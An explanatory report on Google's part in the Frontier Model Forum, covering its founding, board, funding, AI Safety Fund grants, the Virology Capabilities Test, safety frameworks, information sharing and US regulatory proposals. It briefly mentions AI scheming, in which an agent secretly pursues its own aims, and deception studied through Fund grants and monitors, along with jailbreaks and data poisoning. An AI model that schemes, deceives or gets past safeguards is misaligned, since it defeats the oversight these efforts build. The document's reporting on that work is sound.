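# Google, the Frontier Model Forum and industry self-governance of AI

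## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and how did Google help found it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that works on the safety and security of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum writes guidance on how to test these models and manage their risks, runs a private channel for members to share information about threats, and manages a research grant fund, the AI Safety Fund. It is an example of self-governance, in which companies set and apply their own rules, because membership is voluntary and the guidance is not legally binding.

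### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, which were public pledges on safety that carry no legal penalty of their own. The administration was also considering binding rules. According to the fact sheet, available in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it was drafting an executive order on AI and meant to pursue bipartisan legislation. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that two senators had already proposed a bill to examine whether advanced AI could help people develop bioweapons.

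The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' eight pledges. In the second, they promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. They intended all eight to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The Forum thus at least partly fulfilled a promise its founders had made less than a week earlier. The wording of the two texts also suggests a connection, since the founders' list of objectives repeats word for word the eighth commitment's three examples of society's great challenges (climate change, the early detection of cancer, and cyber threats). Biden and Vice President Harris had also called in the chief executives of the same four companies that May. This evidence doesn't establish whether the pledge or the plan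 for the Forum came first. Four companies are unlikely to have conceived and launched a joint body in five days, so they may well have been planning it while they negotiated the pledge.

Ee and O'Brien saw a practical benefit in this order of events because a White House endorsement of information sharing might ease researchers' worries that antitrust law might limit safety cooperation between competing AI companies.

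### The joint announcement and Google's part in it

The four companies published one text on 26 July 2023. The version on the company's own blog, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, sets four objectives:

- to advance AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do and how safe they are;
- to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology and its limits;
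- to share knowledge about trust and safety risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support applications that address society's greatest challenges.

The Forum's three mandates are still research, best practices and information sharing. By September 2024, it no longer had the founders' fourth objective as a separate aim. It now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks.

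The founders opened membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, demonstrated a strong commitment to the models' safety through both technical and institutional measures, and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work, for instance by taking part in joint projects. They did not specify who would judge an applicant's commitment to safety or by what measure.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company was excited to share technical expertise with other leading firms, and added, "We're all going to need to work together to make sure AI benefits everyone." Anna Makanju of OpenAI was the only one of the four executives to say that realising AI's potential would require "oversight and governance". This difference matters little, since all four companies had put their names to a text that called for "appropriate guardrails".

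Google was a founder on the same footing as the other three companies, supplied a spokesman, and took a seat on the board. Because the announcement was a joint text, outsiders cannot tell from it how much of the Forum was Google's idea. They also do not know which company proposed the Forum, who drafted the objectives, or what Google asked for and did not get. The announcement names Google as the founding member, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

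### Legal form, board and money

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, which means it falls under the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations from income tax. These associations promote the common interests of a line of business, whereas charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), must serve the public. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but they can't claim a charitable deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(6) organisation.

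The Forum is legally classed with trade associations, but on its website, in *Our mission*, it promises "public benefits related to AI safety and security" and states that it does not lobby. This is the Forum's own policy, since the tax code allows 501(c)(6) organizations to lobby. In line with this policy, Meserole (2026) promised in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, to inform the debate without advocating particular measures.

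Chris Meserole is the Forum's executive director. The founders named him in a second joint statement on 25 October 2023, which OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) reproduces. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed its initiative on AI and emerging technology. He did not hire his first employee until March 2024.

An operating board of company representatives oversees him. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, which the website Siviq republishes. The directors were not paid by the Forum and worked for it an average of one hour a week. Google's first director seems to have been Nicklas Lundblad. The return does not list employers, but the other directors it names came from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

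By December 2025, Owen Larter held Google's seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists him as Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs at Google DeepMind, a job that involves representing the company to governments and the public. The directors from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also held posts in policy or global affairs. The companies' technical staff take part below board level, in standing groups on subjects such as biosafety and cybersecurity, which the Forum described in an August 2024 progress update.

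Member fees pay for all this. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The 2024 figure matches the $2,000,000 in dues on its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum spent only $1,026,420 that year, including $401,888 on staff, $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising.

The Forum does not list its fee on its membership page, but the totals would fit a flat $500,000 per company per year. Four companies paying that would contribute $2 million, and six, after Amazon and Meta joined, would contribute $3 million. If that guess is right, Google's share of the budget fell from a quarter to a sixth. Either way, the Forum is a small office, and most of the experts it draws on work for its members.

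### Two definitions of a frontier model

Who may join depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has changed its definition. In July 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The White House had defined the scope of its commitments similarly, naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of the models that a new one would have to surpass.

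By September 2024 the Forum had broadened its membership test. It now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or in assessments of high-risk capabilities.

When the Forum launched on 26 July 2023, GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic) and PaLM 2 (Google) were among the most advanced models in existence. Read literally, the founders' definition excluded all three, because a frontier model had to exceed the most advanced existing models. Only a stronger successor, still in the laboratory, would have qualified. Under the 12-month test, they only had to exceed models in wide use by 26 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and all three easily did.

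The same exercise can be done for 4 June 2026, the day Meserole testified. He cited scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. The best models had scored roughly 60% at the start of 2025. Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, the leaders at the start of 2026, all scored around 80%, and Anthropic's newer Mythos scored 93%. The Forum asks for a range of benchmarks, but this one is enough to show how the two tests can give different results.

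| Date | Model | 2023 definition | 12-month definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 | No: already released, and part of the standard to beat | Yes: stronger than anything in wide use by July 2022 |
| 26 July 2023 | An unreleased model stronger than all of these | Yes | Yes |
| 4 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 | No: Mythos is stronger | Yes: stronger than the models in wide use by June 2025 |
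| 4 June 2026 | GPT-4 | No | No: stronger models had been in wide use for over a year |

Under the founders' definition, a company would no longer have a frontier model once a rival released a better one. The later definition lets a company trail the leaders by up to about a year. The Forum says it deliberately chose the wider definition to include more of those who could contribute to its work.

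Lawmakers instead set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York. Regulators can check a quantity of computing against a fixed number, but ranking models across a range of benchmarks takes judgement, which the Forum exercises itself when deciding who can be a member.

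### The missing Advisory Board

In July 2023, the founders promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months" that would guide the Forum's strategy and priorities and represent a range of backgrounds and perspectives. They repeated the promise that October, and in December Meserole wrote that the Forum would announce the board in 2024. In September 2024, an earlier version of the Forum's *Our mission* still promised a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society.

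The Forum appears never to have formed the advisory board. Its December 2025 annual report lists no board other than the operating board, and by September 2026 the promise was no longer on the website. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its news and papers from the launch to the summer of 2026, includes no announcement of an advisory board. (The AI Safety Fund was to have an advisory committee that included independent experts, but its role was limited to grants.) Outsiders attend the Forum's workshops and can comment on some of its drafts, but they lack the standing voice in its priorities that the founders had described. The board that sets those priorities consists of company staff.

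### Who belongs to it now

Amazon, Meta and Inflection were the only three of the seven companies behind the White House commitments that were not in the Forum when it began. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum said it had required both to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development process. The launch announcement had set a stricter capability test, requiring members to develop and deploy such models.

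Meanwhile, the safety test for membership became more specific. By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The company also had to show that its internal reviews could delay or suspend a model's release, that it supported outside evaluations, and that it would fund the Forum for at least three years. The page contains no penalty for a member that later falls short of these entry conditions.

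Inflection never joined, and no company has joined since Amazon and Meta. In June 2026, Meserole testified that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is not a member.

Meta's membership has since become slightly less certain. Late in 2026 the Forum published a scheme for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards, by how much they could help a cyber attacker. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes supportive statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (from Larter), Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. A missing quotation is weak evidence that a company has left, and neither Meta nor the Forum appears to have announced a departure. The latest firm evidence is Meserole's count in June, which includes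 Meta.

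## What have the Forum and its AI Safety Fund produced?

The AI Safety Fund is the largest pool of money behind the Forum's work. It totals $12 million, four times the Forum's operating revenue for fiscal 2025.

### The Fund's donors and grants

The Forum's four founding companies created the Fund with four philanthropic donors in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the philanthropic donors as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). The eight donors committed over $10 million to independent researchers, mainly to develop new tests for dangerous capabilities in models. The companies called the Fund an important part of keeping their White House promise to help outsiders find and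 report vulnerabilities in AI systems.

In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum gave the Fund's size as $12 million. It did not explain the increase, and its *AI Safety Fund* web page still gives the older figure of "$10 million+".

Neither Google nor the Forum appears to have published how much each donor gave. For illustration, Google would have given $1.5 million if all eight donors had contributed equally to the $12 million, or $3 million if the four companies had paid the whole sum in equal shares.

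The Fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, which began in April 2024, and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. The average grant rose from about $333,000 to about $473,000. The first recipients worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deception by AI. The second round added cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

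These two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before any administrative costs. But Meserole wrote in the same annual report that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through the Fund, which would leave less than $2 million.

The Forum has not explained the difference of roughly $800,000. Further grants could account for some of it. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) list several grants from the Forum to their organisation, the biosecurity group SecureBio. One supported work on operational security, which does not match the project for which SecureBio won a grant in the second round. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

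### Who chooses the grantees

At first the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the Fund. The companies still had a voice from the start, because the founders promised the Fund an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

In the first round, the Fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It also funded only research on deployed models, so researchers could not use the grants to study a model that a company was still testing or had decided to keep for internal use, even if it was the company's most capable.

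The Fund opened the second round to applications in late 2024 and received over 100 proposals, so roughly one in ten succeeded. In June 2025, before the Fund made the awards, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. The Forum's current page on the Fund doesn't name a selection committee either.

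The takeover removed a layer of separation between the companies and the grants. Company staff make up the Forum's board, so Google and its competitors oversee the organisation that now manages grants for finding dangers in their products. There is no sign so far that this has led to timid choices of project. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Either project could produce results awkward for the companies. But Meridian's call for proposals set the subjects of that round, so a round that the Forum designs alone would better test its independence.

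### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Forum's main example of the Fund's achievements is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025. It measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, meaning researchers learn it more from colleagues and failed experiments than from textbooks. It is also dual-use, because it could help someone either develop a vaccine or misuse a virus.

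The test has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built it:

1. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience. The average was almost six years.
2. Sixty-eight of these experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.
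3. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it.
4. Non-experts tried to answer the questions with the help of web searches, and the team removed those they could answer.

SecureBio also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. To obtain a human baseline, it gave virologists questions in the areas where they said they had the most expertise.

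The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the same questions they answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it in the 81st percentile. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the results were published.

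Scores have since risen further. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a much higher one from the summer of 2026.

| Who took the test | Score | Who ran it |
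|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own specialities | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (pre-release) | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because xAI ran the test itself and may have used different settings. xAI and SecureBio also switched off some safeguards for the 2026 tests, so the scores measure how well the models can answer the questions rather than how much an ordinary user could get out of them.

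It is less clear what the scores mean for the risk of an attack. Each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio interprets the low human average as a sign that individual experts often miss that consensus. Models have read far more of the field than any one person, which may make them good at reproducing the majority view but not necessarily at making an experiment work. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the answer key, which led SecureBio to ask how long expert opinion can remain the standard. In February 2026, Mueller and Donoughe still regarded the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

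Companies can therefore draw very different conclusions from a high score. Grok 4.6 scored three times the expert average, yet xAI judged that the model fell below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and would give only limited help to someone already trained. The test may also be becoming less useful for telling models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer provide useful information, although the hardest ones still do.

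The test is nonetheless widely used. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counts it among the three benchmarks that appear most often in AI companies' assessments of biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three companies' reports, found that Google included an early variant in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was the only one of the three to give labelled confidence intervals for its result, but also the only one to leave out the human baseline, so readers could not tell that the model had outscored most experts.

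This is the clearest documented case in which Google's safety testing used work the Fund paid for. The Fund is only partly responsible, since SecureBio has other backers and also licenses its tests directly to AI companies.

A second funded benchmark has had less time to gain users. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help with a bacterial attack. In December 2025 the Forum was still waiting for a review of whether publishing the prompts would be dangerous.

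### Reports on frontier safety frameworks

Much of the Forum's own writing concerns frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will test models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches a given threshold. The Forum published four technical reports on these frameworks between April and August 2025, covering capability assessment, risk classification and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessment. A fifth report, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026. The Forum had also issued 18 shorter briefs by the end of July 2026.

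The reports mostly describe what companies already do and which problems they have not solved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that members are still working on standard methods for assessing capabilities and on ways to show by experiment that safeguards work. They have not settled how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, and the Forum wants public debate on that question. Some of the briefs give more concrete advice. One from March 2025 proposes that companies publish some biosafety test results, show others only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private.

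Members do not have to follow any of this, but the membership rules require them to publish their own guidelines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

There is only slight evidence that the reports changed Google's framework. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, nearly six months before the Forum's first brief on what such a framework should contain. The second followed in February 2025, before any of the technical reports. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists the Forum's technical reports in a footnote among the documents behind a "broader conversation" that informed it. The others came from the British government,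 the evaluation group METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats this acknowledgement, and neither version attributes a particular rule to the Forum.

The main changes to Google's framework are also hard to trace to the Forum. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, which is outside the Forum's main focus on weapons and cyber attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) credited collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government for that update, but did not name the Forum. In April 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch significant but less severe risks. Since Google had a framework first, it may have influenced the Forum's reports at least as much as they influenced Google.

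The lack of a binding common standard matters more because Google's text lets the company consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. A careless competitor could therefore lower the level of protection that Google considers sufficient.

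### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing sensitive information with one another. Before that, the Forum had arranged a few briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Company experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what competitors could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

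- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyber attacks or acting autonomously.

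Only member companies receive the information. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, and its public accounts mention no duty to disclose a particular discovery, no deadline and no penalty for withholding information. They also do not specify whether all six members receive everything that is shared.

The Forum reported its first results in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It said that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts. The update gives no number of exchanges, no company names, and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable because attackers can use a published jailbreak. But a yearly total would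 reveal nothing dangerous, and without one, outsiders have to take the Forum's word that the information sharing works.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were using the Forum to share ways of detecting adversarial distillation by Chinese developers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is adversarial when done on a large scale and against the terms of service of the company whose model is copied. Meserole told Congress in June that the copy acquires the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. Exchanging detection methods with direct competitors would be a real change of practice for Google, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, since distillation lets rivals reproduce an expensive product cheaply. Bloomberg's report is therefore weak evidence that Google would share information that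 protected the public but hurt its own business.

The founders had promised a channel that would also reach governments and other interested parties. The Forum now plans to start with a trial involving non-member AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a developer might tell a government agency about a new capability or early test results. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency.

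### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's late-2026 scheme gives companies a common way to rate jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little use to an attacker, while others unlock dangerous cyber capabilities. Without a shared scale, companies may rate the same technique differently or fix minor problems first.

Under the new scale, an assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Together, the scores determine its tier. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale, developed with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project, in July 2026.

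Version 1.0 is a preliminary guide. The Frontier Model Forum still has to test whether different assessors give similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. It has not announced any requirement for members to rate the jailbreaks they find, publish the ratings or fix the worst ones within a set time. Larter, Google's director on the Forum's board, said that Google DeepMind had contributed to the first version, but he did not say whether the company had started using it to decide which jailbreaks to fix.

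## How does the Forum fit Google's policy of industry-led standards?

Since 2023 Google has argued that governments should regulate AI through existing agencies, guided by technical standards that companies help to write. The Forum suits this policy because it develops shared practices that these standards can draw on. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further and proposed a new body that could eventually keep a dangerous model off the US market.

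### Google's position from 2023 to 2025

In a May 2023 white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Google called for regulation in proportion to risk, alongside common standards and shared best practices. In the blog post that introduced the paper, Kent Walker suggested that leading companies could form a "Global Forum on AI", modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist material online. Two months later Google co-founded the Frontier Model Forum. Google had publicly favoured a body of this kind before the companies made their White House commitments, though this does not prove that the Forum was Google's idea.

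In June 2023, between the white paper and the Forum's launch, Google answered a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system over a new "Department of AI". The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Existing regulators would be the spokes, applying NIST's advice in their own fields, such as medicine or banking.

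Unlike Google, two of the Forum's other founders wanted a new government agency at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for one that would license the most capable models, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also backed a new agency.

The system Google recommended has the advantage that a medical regulator already understands hospitals. But it has a gap, because a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is not obvious which sector's regulator should test it. The Forum works on this type of risk, so it partly fills this gap, but it has no legal power.

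Google was less welcoming to state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google asked for substantial amendments, and trade associations it supports opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mainly on disclosure, became law in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it, but Google does not appear to have done so, and industry associations again objected.

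In March 2025, between these two bills, Google sent the Trump administration its recommendations for a national AI Action Plan. It asked for federal preemption, meaning a US law that would override state laws on frontier models, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It also wanted Washington to promote market-driven technical standards abroad. How much preemption would weaken regulation depends on the federal law that replaces the state ones. Google has not obtained preemption so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws.

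Google was more accommodating in Europe. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code, and companies could comment on the drafts. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and that some requirements could expose trade secrets. Google was still willing to accept a standard that industry had not written, at least where a law already applied and the alternative was to prove compliance in some other way.

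### What Google says the Forum is for

Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* describes the Forum's purpose in modest terms, as furthering "the safe and responsible development of frontier AI models". The page lists the Forum under industry coalitions, with groups like MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and a coalition that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content. It lists the White House commitments and Google's work with the US and British AI safety institutes under a separate heading on governments.

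That page does not describe the Forum as a substitute for legislation or a way to influence it. The founders came closer to doing so in their 2023 announcement, when they promised to share knowledge with policymakers and develop standardised evaluations. The idea that the Forum is part of a Google strategy for shaping law is an inference from how well its work matches the company's policy. Anthropic also belongs to the Forum but endorsed a state law that Google did not, so membership does not commit a company to Google's view of regulation.

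### How a company's practice can become a legal benchmark

A practice that begins inside one company can acquire legal weight in three steps:

1. A company publishes a frontier safety framework, as Google DeepMind did in May 2024.
2. An industry body compares its members' frameworks and describes what they have in common, as the Forum did in its technical reports of 2025.
3. A law, regulator or standards body refers to this common practice. A company that does much less than its peers then has to justify the difference.

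California's SB 53 is a test of this route. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Google. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

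The subjects of the Forum's reports overlap heavily with the contents that the law prescribes:

| Subject of the Forum's reports | What the framework must describe under SB 53 | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment, risk classification and thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Where to set the thresholds |
| Safeguards | How it reduces the risks that its assessments find | Which safeguards to use |
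| Third-party assessment | How it uses outside assessors | Which assessors to use and how much they test |

SB 53 clearly turned company practice into a legal duty, but this overlap is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the law. SB 53 does not name the Forum, and both could have drawn on an earlier source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with risk thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's first technical report came out almost a year later.

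The Forum could matter more in how California applies the law. If the attorney general accused Google of ignoring an industry-consensus practice on thresholds, Google could cite a Forum report to show that its rivals did the same. The reports mostly describe what members already do, so a member could meet this benchmark without changing anything. The Forum's members have not reached a consensus on the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

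Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, but empowers public bodies to check their claims. The law also goes beyond voluntary practice by requiring companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those implementing the law still have to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and their decision matters outside California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

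### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. He wanted a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, since staff and computing power would be expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

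The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases it openly.
2. The developer submits the model for review up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology. It can also look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
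4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for deploying a frontier model in the US market.

The body would at first consult the companies on its tests but should later build its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

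The plan keeps two elements of Google's 2023 policy, technical standards and a large role for industry expertise. It departs from that policy by giving one new organisation the job of judging general-purpose models. The fifth step is the largest change, because a company would need the body's approval before selling its product. That is closer to the licensing Altman had asked for in 2023 than to the hub-and-spoke system Google recommended a month later. The early stage is much less strict. It allows a review of "up to 30 days" but sets no minimum, so a company could comply with the wording while giving the testers only a few days.

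Hassabis's call for a U.S.-led AI watchdog may represent Google's position or only his own. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls the text a personal manifesto, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* refers to "Google's proposal". Hassabis signed it with his company title but did not commit Google to anything in it. Google's later work on a standards body with two competitors suggests the company supports at least the general idea.

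*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the rivals who praised the proposal.

### Why the White House plan stalled

The administration was already considering something similar. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body modelled on FINRA. According to Fortune (2026), the new body would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The law explicitly allows the SEC to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, although Congress granted that authority for financial markets.

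In early August the White House brought together Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government would review frontier models. The result was a voluntary framework, which the government did not publish (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

The more ambitious plan, a regulator like FINRA, failed in late summer. A draft executive order to create it circulated in the White House but did not win enough support within the administration. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, publicly opposed such a regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns in an August phone call with President Trump, according to 龙, in *纳德拉呼吁AI治理去中心化*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House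 then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

Self-regulation was only partly the companies' choice. They first sought a body with federal oversight, and when the government declined to create one, they chose to continue without that oversight.

### The plan for SAFA

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting regularly since July in a working group below chief executive level. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create a testing and auditing body themselves and could not depend on US government support. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

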